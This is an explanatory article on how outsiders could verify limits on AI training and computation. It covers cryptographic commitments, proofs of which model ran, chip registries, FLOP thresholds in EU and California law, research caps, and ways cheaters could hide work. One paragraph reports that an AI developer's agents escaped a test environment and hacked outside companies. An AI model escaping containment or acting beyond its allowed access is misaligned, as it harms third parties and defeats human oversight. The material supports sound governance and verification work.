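# Verifiable limits on what an AI system may compute or infer

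## What a verifiable limit is and how one can be checked

A verifiable limit on an AI system is a rule about what the system or its operator may do, with a way for an outsider to check whether the operator has followed it. Most proposals limit how much computation a company or country may use for AI, and for what purposes. Some limit the data a system may access, and a few limit what it may infer from that data. The methods come from cryptography, chip design and nuclear arms control. The field is young. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found only a handful of papers between 2023 and 2025 that explicitly addressed verifying frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

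In a typical case, a developer tells a rival government that its data center full of AI chips trains no models and only serves one that has passed an agreed set of safety tests. The government wants proof, but the developer will not show it the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy of them has the model. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, gives both parts of the developer's claim as examples of claims worth checking: that the chips only run models and do not train them, and that the model they serve is the one that passed its tests.

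Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights. A program feeds the model a great deal of text or other data and adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the outputs. Fine-tuning, which shapes a model's behavior later, is also training. Running a model means computing an answer to a question without changing the weights. AI chips are processors that do very many multiplications and additions at once, and a data center is a building that supplies thousands of them with power, cooling and fast connections. The same chips can both train and run models, which makes it hard for the rival government to tell what they are being used for. A satellite photograph will show the building, but Baker and colleagues observe that locating a data center falls far short of determining how its owner uses it.

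In computer security terms, the developer is the prover, the party that claims to have kept a limit, and the rival government is the verifier, the party that checks that claim. In a treaty between two states, each state would usually be both.

### Computation, data and conclusions

The developer's promise not to train is a limit on computation. Such a limit can also be a cap, for example on the total arithmetic in a training run, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Computation gets most of the attention because it needs large physical equipment. Chips can be counted, and few firms can make the best ones. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure, and stored data and algorithms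 are hard to track because they take up hardly any space.

A limit on data access restricts which files, databases or sensors a system can read, during training or afterwards. For example, a treaty might keep certain biological sequences out of training sets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that data can be controlled in theory, but that it is extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied it.

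A limit on conclusions applies to data that the system already holds with permission. Suppose a hospital lets a system read pharmacy orders and the appointment calendar but not diagnoses. The system may work out who has HIV from the drugs and clinics without breaking any rule about access. Verification can also expose information through inference. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, warns that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments, and more if the rival combined them with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption.

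The word "inference" can cause confusion because engineers use it to mean running a model, while in ordinary English it means a conclusion drawn from evidence. Harack and colleagues define inference as the use of a model to do work, but in the same report they also describe the verifier making inferences about the prover's compliance. Daley writes of both "inference-time scaling", which means spending more computation while a model runs, and "collateral inference", which means learning secrets from compliance data. A "limit on inference" could therefore be a cap on how much a data center runs its models or a ban on deducing certain facts, and these need quite different checks. "Verifiable inference", a common phrase in the technical papers, has only the engineers' sense and means proof that a stated model produced a stated output. Writing "running a model" or "drawing a conclusion" instead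 of "inference" avoids the ambiguity.

### Proving something without showing it

How can the developer prove anything about weights it refuses to show? It can start with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string or to recover the weights from it. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. On the day the model passes its tests, the developer gives the rival government the hash of the weights. The government learns nothing useful about the model, but the developer can no longer present a different set of weights as the tested one. (For contents that are easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, designers mix in a secret random number first.)

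A digital signature is a code attached to a message to show who signed it. The signer makes the code with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from the secret key and that nobody has altered the message since.

Hashes and signatures do not prove which weights a developer actually ran. The developer could commit to the approved weights, sign a statement that it is running them, and run something else, and the signature would still be valid. The verifier needs a way to link the committed file to the computation that took place while keeping the file private. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes an arrangement in which one party runs agreed code on its own private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right code ran on the right data. Two techniques aim to make this possible.

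A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a stated computation gave a stated result. Anyone can check it, and it reveals nothing else about the input data. For large models, producing such a proof has taken far longer than computing the answer it certifies, though the difference is shrinking.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that shields code and data from the machine's owner and operator. The verifier and the party being checked both inspect a program in advance, the chip runs it on data nobody outside can read, and a digital signature shows which program produced the result. The verifier has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

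Proofs also differ in how much they guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a deliberately modest guarantee, under which a client can detect that a server used a model whose behavior differs substantially from the intended one. This would expose a complete replacement of the model, but it would not assure the rival government that the model hadn't been slightly altered.

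### Why "nothing else happened" is the hard part

Suppose the developer has now proved that the approved model produced every answer in its log. The rival government still does not know what the other chips in the building were doing, or what the same chips did at other times. The developer has proved the positive claim that this work was done as stated, but not the negative claim that nothing else was done. Harack and colleagues note that the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. A state without them has no comparable way to prove that it has none. Similarly, a government can give a credible account of what one research team did but have great trouble showing that no other team exists.

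*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire between a data center and the outside world and hashing the traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes. Later it picks some of them, and the prover has to send the original data to a secure facility, which compares the data with the hashes and replays the declared work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier tests *k* at random, the probability of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 tests give a 96% chance, regardless of the total number of records.

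Random sampling can check the entries on a list with little effort, but an operator with something to hide will leave it off the list. The taps are meant to make the list complete for one building by recording whatever crosses its boundary. Even then, the design makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building but does not directly prevent the work. Cankaya and colleagues treat the problem of a second data center, unknown to the verifier, as out of scope.

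Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what states declare about their nuclear material, uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq in 1991. In 1995, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy, the agency's board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should test whether declarations are both correct and complete. Completeness is still harder to verify. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives the results for the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol granting wider access. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

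Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and adapted it to AI. Their verifier has four things to establish:

- The prover did the work it declared. (The model in use is the one whose hash the rival government holds.)
- The declared work obeys the rules. (That model did pass the tests.)
- Known data centers did no undeclared work. (No rack in the building is training something on the side.)
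- No hidden data centers exist. (There is no second building.)

A cheater will exploit whichever of these the verifier checks least well, so a scheme is roughly as good as its weakest part. Most schemes therefore need both a check on declared work and a search for undeclared work. Even a flawless zero-knowledge proof for every answer the approved model gives would not show whether a secret training run was taking place.

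Computing power is finite, as Harack and colleagues stress, so a verifier can estimate how much undeclared work a site could have done. If the verifier knows how many chips the site has and can match nearly all of their working time to declared jobs, only the remainder is free for anything else. The argument fails for chips the verifier does not know about, and secret chip production would make the whole account misleading. It also fails for small jobs. Baker and colleagues focus on jobs that take thousands of high-end chips several months, partly because small violations are hard to tell from statistical noise. In practice, the verifier can rule out only large undeclared jobs.

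*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a stricter draft treaty, requires operators to declare their workloads and a treaty body to coordinate reruns. Where the available methods cannot give sufficient assurance, the operator must power the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. This also means verifying a negative claim, but it is much easier to check that chips are off than to check that running chips are not being used for training.

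How much doubt a verifier should tolerate is a political question. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States was asking for seven, and that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which seismographs could not always distinguish from earthquakes. Daley writes of AI that "we will not prove the negative" and proposes the lower bar of detecting serious cheating early enough to respond.

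### Four routes to evidence

A brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which gives the views of its independent scientists and not necessarily those of the UN, lists four ways to check on a developer: human-led audits, software mechanisms, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protections. Auditors need some access and some trust. Software can keep records that are difficult to falsify, possibly using cryptography, and hardware can attest to what the chips did. An engineer who helped set up a secret data center could report it, even though no device in the declared data center can detect it. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as relatively simple and close to ready, but say their success depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are.

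The board expects some properties to be checkable now or soon, including the amount of computing power, how it is split between training and running models, where the chips are located, where training data came from, and whether safety-test procedures were followed. It is much less hopeful about verifying what happens inside a model, where present techniques are not good enough to convince an outsider. Its list of verifiable properties includes computing capacity and data use but not the conclusions a system draws.

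Interest in these methods grew quickly in 2026. On May 17, the research organization FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop in San Francisco on assurance and verification of AI development, which brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI's account, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), singles out proof of which model version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and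 more than 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, though they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Such tools are needed because no company wants to slow down alone, so each company and country would need a way to verify that all the others were keeping to the agreement, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, examined how governments could turn broad safety goals into concrete claims that someone can check.

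## Writing a limit on computation that can be measured

Inspectors could not check compliance with a ban on "dangerous AI", so drafters look for a measurable proxy for the danger, and most choose computation. The most familiar limit caps the total FLOP in a single training run. A drafter could instead cap the number of chips in a cluster (a group wired together to work on the same job) or the share of a company's computing used for AI research. A waiting period would stop a company from using each new model in its own research for some months. The bluntest rule would allow chips to run only approved models.

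People who propose measurable limits on computation tend to admit that they are using computation as a stand-in for risk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy for risk". They suggest that governments might ideally approve a safety case for each system, a structured argument that it is safe, but they think the field understands AI safety too poorly for that.

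### Counting the operations in a training run

Two numbers are enough for a rough total: how many parameters the model has (another word for its weights) and how many tokens of text it trains on. A token is a word or a piece of one. The standard estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

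A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25. With 200 billion parameters, the same text takes 1.8 × 10^25. The developer could bring the larger model back under 10^25 by stopping at about 8 trillion tokens, so a cap on FLOP limits the product of the two numbers and neither one alone. (In a "mixture of experts" design each token passes through only part of the network, and only the parameters in that part count.)

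A verifier who knows neither number can estimate the computation from the chips. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, perform 10^25 operations in 29 days.

The formula describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This can make a model much more capable, but the count of pretraining tokens leaves out the computation it takes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw model predicts text (lower is better), does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Kaplan is chief science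 officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from differing test set-ups, so small gaps mean little, but it is hard to explain that way why GPT-4.5 scored twelve points lower despite its better loss.

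Synthetic data is text that another model generated for training. Generating it takes about two operations per parameter per token. If a trillion-parameter model generates one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the example above, that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP, raising the total for the 100-billion-parameter run from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25. Whether the run exceeds the limit then depends on whether the drafter counts the compute used to generate the data.

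A model can also do better by computing for longer when it answers a question, and a cap on training compute does not limit this. For example, a 100-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP on that question.

The laws include more computation than the formula does. A recital of the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total, and California's SB 53 includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Neither includes the computation that customers use. These wider definitions are better, but only the developer has the records needed to calculate the total. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI have no figure for training computation, including many of the newest leading models. Kaplan wrote that outsiders'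 estimates for Claude models were usually too high.

### Thresholds in law and in drafts

| Rule | Threshold | What follows above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with extra safety duties | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Safety reporting, with more duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
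| California AB 1 | 10^25 FLOP | Stricter duties than SB 53, with outside evaluators inside companies | Bill |
| California SB 27 | 10^25 FLOP | A cap on research computing and a waiting period, for the largest developers | Bill |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Published proposal |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | Published proposal |

The two laws in force use a compute threshold to decide whom the rules apply to. A developer can train a model of any size if it accepts the duties that come with it. SB 53 was the first American legislation to use such a threshold, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot avoid the law by changing the number format.

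A number in a statute is hard to change. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to objections to SB 53 by raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, leaving out models below the computing threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. Lowering the 10^26 figure therefore takes another law. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that AB 1 is an attempt to pass one. The EU's threshold is easier to change because the European Commission can amend it as algorithms improve.

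Only the treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above a set amount of computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward superintelligence, published it in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, but smaller runs would need neither. By the standard formula, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would fall just below the limit, while a 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens would use nine times the limit. The draft estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the ban would prevent anyone from repeating either run. MIRI argues for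 such a low limit because it says nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and guessing too high would be far worse than guessing too low.

When Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that even 10^25 was too low. He said it was about 100 times below the 10^27 or so of the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The highest estimate in Epoch's database is 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. That is close to Sacks's figure for the leading models, though Anthropic's own figures are not.

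### How fast a fixed threshold loosens

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, Kaplan wrote in December, including some that advanced the frontier. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, passes on. Two companies competing for the lead therefore differ by a factor of nine or more in the computation behind many of their models, if Epoch's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right. The SB 53 definition covers GPT-6 Astra and leaves out most of the year's Claude models. (Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.)

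Kaplan's explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning that better designs, training methods and data produce the same ability with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put many tests on a single scale so that they could compare models that had not been given the same test. They estimated that algorithmic progress made the same amount of computation about six times as effective each year.

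At that rate, a run of *T* FLOP carried out *t* years from now will achieve what takes *T* × 6^*t* FLOP today. A fixed threshold becomes twice as permissive every 4.6 months, ten times as permissive in a little over 15 months, and 36 times as permissive in two years. By then, the model in the earlier example, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would be as good as one that takes 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP today and still be under the European threshold.

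The treaty draft has the same problem. Its two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, and progress at sixfold a year closes that gap in two years and seven months. After that, a run too small to need approval could produce what only a forbidden run can produce now.

Some estimates are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability might fall sixtyfold a year. At that rate, a fixed threshold loosens tenfold in under seven months. A commenter objected that the result rests mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are thought to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so the next developer to reach the same level needs far less. This is a fair criticism of sixtyfold as a general rate, but it also means that a threshold based on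 the computation an inefficient model needed will be out of date very soon.

A computation threshold slows progress even if it is loosened over time. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Multiplying this by sixfold annual progress in algorithms gives combined growth of roughly 26-fold a year. A hard cap would stop the growth in computation but not the progress in algorithms. The estimate is crude because the two figures describe different sets of models, but it suggests that a cap alone would remove a little less than half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

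The obvious fix is to lower the limit over time. To keep up with sixfold yearly progress, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows for such changes after the agreement takes effect. But small machines can reach a low limit quickly. At the H100 rate used above, a single server with eight chips would need almost ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 36 days to reach 10^22, and there are a great many such servers. Each cut would also cover more developers with less money, which is already Sacks's complaint about 10^25, and would move the limit closer to jobs too small for a verifier to notice.

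Another reply is that small runs may benefit less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little or even hurt in small training runs and help more as the runs grow. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. If many advances are like this, developers held to small runs will miss part of the sixfold gain. Davidson was writing about whether AI research could speed itself up, not about treaties, and nobody seems to have measured how much this effect would help a treaty.

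A drafter could also limit the result of training instead of the effort. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms also lower loss, so a limit on loss does not loosen as algorithms improve, but it does not cover reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One, Radar Digital reports, is that developers might respond by doing more reinforcement learning, with new risks to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure loss on different texts, so their numbers are not comparable. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI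 contributes to building its successors. These measures are more closely related to the dangers people fear, but are much harder for an inspector to quantify.

MIRI's main answer is to restrict the research itself. The sixfold rate comes from a period when thousands of people were free to look for better algorithms and had more chips to test them on every year. If they stop, the threshold should remain effective for longer. In a post, backslashN worries that it may already be late for this. Plan A, a proposal for international slowdown by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would let algorithmic advances become public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Inspectors would have more clusters to watch as frontier models came to need less computation.

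### Limits on clusters and on what chips may run

To verify a cap on cluster size, inspectors need only count the chips and check how they are connected. The simplest version exempts data centers with too few chips to matter. But capping the number of chips limits how fast an operator can compute, not how much it can compute over time. At the same H100 rate, 5,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in six days and 10^25 in 58. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about that size, in different buildings, could together carry out a large training run over a network, and that a state that had promised not to train large models would have good reason to do this. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

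A rule that chips may only run approved models is stricter, but in one way simpler, because it needs no estimate of FLOP. The verifier has to establish which weights are on the chips and that nobody is changing them, which later sections discuss. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, suggests a similar rule as a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing to serve outside customers.

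The words "outside customers" matter because running a model is also how a company generates synthetic data, produces the attempts scored in reinforcement learning, and has AI agents write the code for the next model. A rule based only on whether weights change would allow all of this until somebody trains on the results. An outside customer can also be an AI company.

### Capping research and making new models wait

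California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit research directly. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026, and its text may change a good deal. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a federal discussion draft would override state laws on model development for three years.

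Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the bill's terms in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they also criticize it at length. The bill's two main limits would begin on April 1, 2027, and apply to a "very large frontier developer". This is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting both computing and staff, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

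Such a developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. For a set period after the last change to a frontier model's weights, the developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its own architectures or training methods. It could still train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the period blank. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the pace of progress or require a minimum amount of computing for safety.

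As an example of what could go in the blanks, Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. They suggested a wait of about nine months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a milder cut, in which research on capabilities (what a model can do) falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%.

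*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. Research needs both people to supply ideas and chips to test them. If labor and total computing stay the same, cutting research's share of computing from 66% to 20% multiplies the pace of progress by (20/66)^0.45, or about 0.58. Sixfold progress a year would become a little under threefold, and a fixed FLOP threshold would take 26 months instead of 15 to loosen tenfold. The exponents are rough guesses, and the calculation assumes that every important developer is under the same cap. Still, it shows why a cap on research and a cap on training work better together.

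Companies keep buying chips, so a cap set as a percentage of a company's total computing allows more research computing over time. If the total grows to 3.3 times its old level, 20% of the new total equals 66% of the old one. To hold research at a fixed level, the percentage has to fall as the total grows, or the total has to be capped too.

The verifier needs a complete account of what the company's chips did, expressed in a common unit. SB 27 counts operations, but Lifland and colleagues object that each developer may choose how to count them and would naturally pick a method that makes its research share look small. Dean and Larsen instead count hours of chip use, converted into equivalent hours on a standard chip such as the H100. This avoids arguments about how hard each chip was working, but somebody still has to set the conversion rates. The bill would require monthly reports on how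 computing is split between reducing risk, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent checks on those reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to publish an allocation of its computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

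To check the waiting period, a verifier has to know when the weights last changed and what every internal user has done with the model since. The company can make the date easy to establish by committing to a hash of each version. It is much harder to establish how the model was used, because the same model on the same chips may be answering a customer one moment and improving a training program the next.

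Both limits also rely on the FLOP threshold and share its problems. Research with models under 10^25 FLOP is exempt, and Lifland and colleagues fear that a newly trained small model will soon outperform any older large model whose waiting period has ended. If progress is sixfold a year, a new model just under 10^25 would match a nine-month-old model that took 3.8 × 10^25, but it would have to be more than 15 months newer to match one that took 10^26. Their fear is therefore premature for the very largest models, unless progress is well above sixfold, but quite realistic for a company whose frontier models take much less than 10^26, as many of Anthropic's do. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also point out that a startup could do research with a large developer's newest model without waiting or affecting the developer's cap, and the results might get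 back to the developer. Their most optimistic estimate is that the bill gains about a year.

### What counts as capabilities research

A cap on capabilities research works only if people can distinguish that research from other work, and often they can't. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more useful. Developers who test whether a model can do dangerous things also learn which training method worked best. A coding agent might spend the morning on a tool that detects misuse and the afternoon on a faster training program, and people could not distinguish the two tasks by their power consumption.

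Dean and Larsen, who also worked on the AI Futures Project's August proposals, restrict doubtful cases by defining capabilities computing as any computing that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these. They list customer conversations separately if the company later trains on them. In their example of a company under no limits, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research, 2% to customer conversations later used for training, and 19% to other customer use. Misuse detection takes 4%, research with little effect on capabilities takes another 4%, and the remaining 7% is idle.

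They concede that a precise definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases, but argue that the important thing is to prevent companies from getting large capability gains out of computing they have put in the other categories. To let outsiders judge, each company would describe perhaps 30 of its supposedly harmless projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they use. Under this rule, a company cannot exempt a project from the cap by giving it a safety purpose as well. This would burden honest safety teams, because whenever their work happened to make models better, it would have to compete with ordinary product research for the same small allowance.

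The August proposals avoid the distinction. Lifland and colleagues would have auditors check that a company publishes all the code and results from its safety allocation, with limited exceptions, rather than decide whether the work was really about safety. A company that used the allocation to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors, and egregious cases would be easy to spot. But publication would also spread any improvements the work produced, and such improvements loosen a limit set as a FLOP threshold.

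SB 27 uses the word "material" to separate forbidden improvements from trivial ones, and Lifland and colleagues think the definition may need to be more specific before anyone can enforce it. The MIRI draft goes furthest and would prohibit both research that advances toward superintelligence and research that would make the agreement itself harder to verify. Some of that research needs few or no chips, so MIRI proposes using interviews and whistleblowers for this part of the agreement.

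## Accounting for every chip and every hour of its use

To check a limit on computation, a verifier needs a record of which chips exist and where they are, and a record of what each chip did. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. In compute accounting, the verifier matches those hours to declared jobs and asks the operator about the rest. If the site has 12,000 chips, about 1.4 million more chip-hours a month go unrecorded, even if the operator logs the other 10,000 chips carefully.

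### Counting chips from the factory onward

Computing equipment is easy to describe in a register. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, an outsider can measure its operations per second, its memory and the connections between devices. Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, any organization that owns or uses AI chips on a large scale would declare which chips it owns and what it uses chips for. They say a registry of individual chips is not strictly necessary for this but makes checking easier.

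States might hesitate to disclose where their data centers are, since a rival could use the list to choose targets. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A declaration of ownership also reveals much less than a declaration of use, because it contains no weights or algorithms.

A verifier can start with the manufacturer's sales records, but these show only the first buyer, and chips can be resold, rented out or moved. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier pick chips at random and confirm who has them and where, at every stage from the factory to their destruction. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and somebody has moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. For the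 same chance, the inspector has to ask for 3,000 if only 1,000 chips have moved, and about 30,000 if 100 have moved. Sampling therefore takes relatively few checks to detect diversions of thousands of chips, the scale that Baker and colleagues care about, but many more to detect small ones. Baker and colleagues would consider exempting people who own only a few chips.

One missing chip proves little, because chips fail and get lost in storage. When a finding is ambiguous like this, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then move to a focused investigation or more intrusive checks if the answer is unsatisfactory.

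A bigger problem is that any registry would start after millions of chips had already shipped. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) in 2023 alone. If the records for that year were 99% complete, 40,000 chips would be missing from them. At the sustained rate for an H100 used earlier, 40,000 chips can perform 10^25 operations in about a week, so a 1% gap in the records could conceal a frontier training run. Chips from a secret factory would not be in the records at all, which is why Harack and colleagues worry so much about secret production.

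Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building and check them against the registry. This works for any number of chips, even one, if the inspectors can choose the time and go where they like. But a visit only shows which chips are in the racks that day.

### Looking for a data center nobody declared

The search for a hidden site has to begin without the owner's help. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), an early survey of the field, sorts ten methods by how much they require of the suspected state. Some, such as satellite imaging and energy monitoring, require no access. Inspections require the state's consent, and location tracking requires rules about the chips.

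Satellite images and power company records reveal more about large sites than small ones. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them draws about 140 megawatts, as much as about 100,000 American homes, and needs cooling equipment and electrical connections that are hard to hide from a satellite. A site with 5,000 draws about 7 megawatts, similar to many factories. Yet 5,000 chips can reach the European threshold in about two months, so a hidden site could break a serious limit and still look ordinary from above.

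Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as supplements that are less robust than their main methods. They are more hopeful about whistleblowers, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. An intelligence agency may not need anyone's cooperation, but other countries will find its reports hard to check, so its evidence may convince only its own government.

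A cheater could spread chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several medium-sized groups of chips could work together over a network. Baker and colleagues count chips in many locations as one cluster if a single organization controls them, and they also consider a cheater who combines a small hidden site with a little undeclared work at a declared one, each too small to count as a violation. They propose lowering the threshold for each check, for example to half the overall limit. The verifier then has to find smaller sites, which photographs and power records are poor at detecting, so it has to rely mainly on counting chips as they leave the factory.

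### Timing a chip's reply

A location check lets the verifier test where a chip is without visiting it. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* kilometers away. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the real distance is usually much less. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers and cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

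A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because nothing can speed a reply up beyond the limit. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because busy networks and indirect cable routes also cause delays. A missing reply is inconclusive too, since the chip may be in China or switched off in a warehouse in Johor. The check also assumes that the secret key has never left the chip, which the hardware designer has to ensure.

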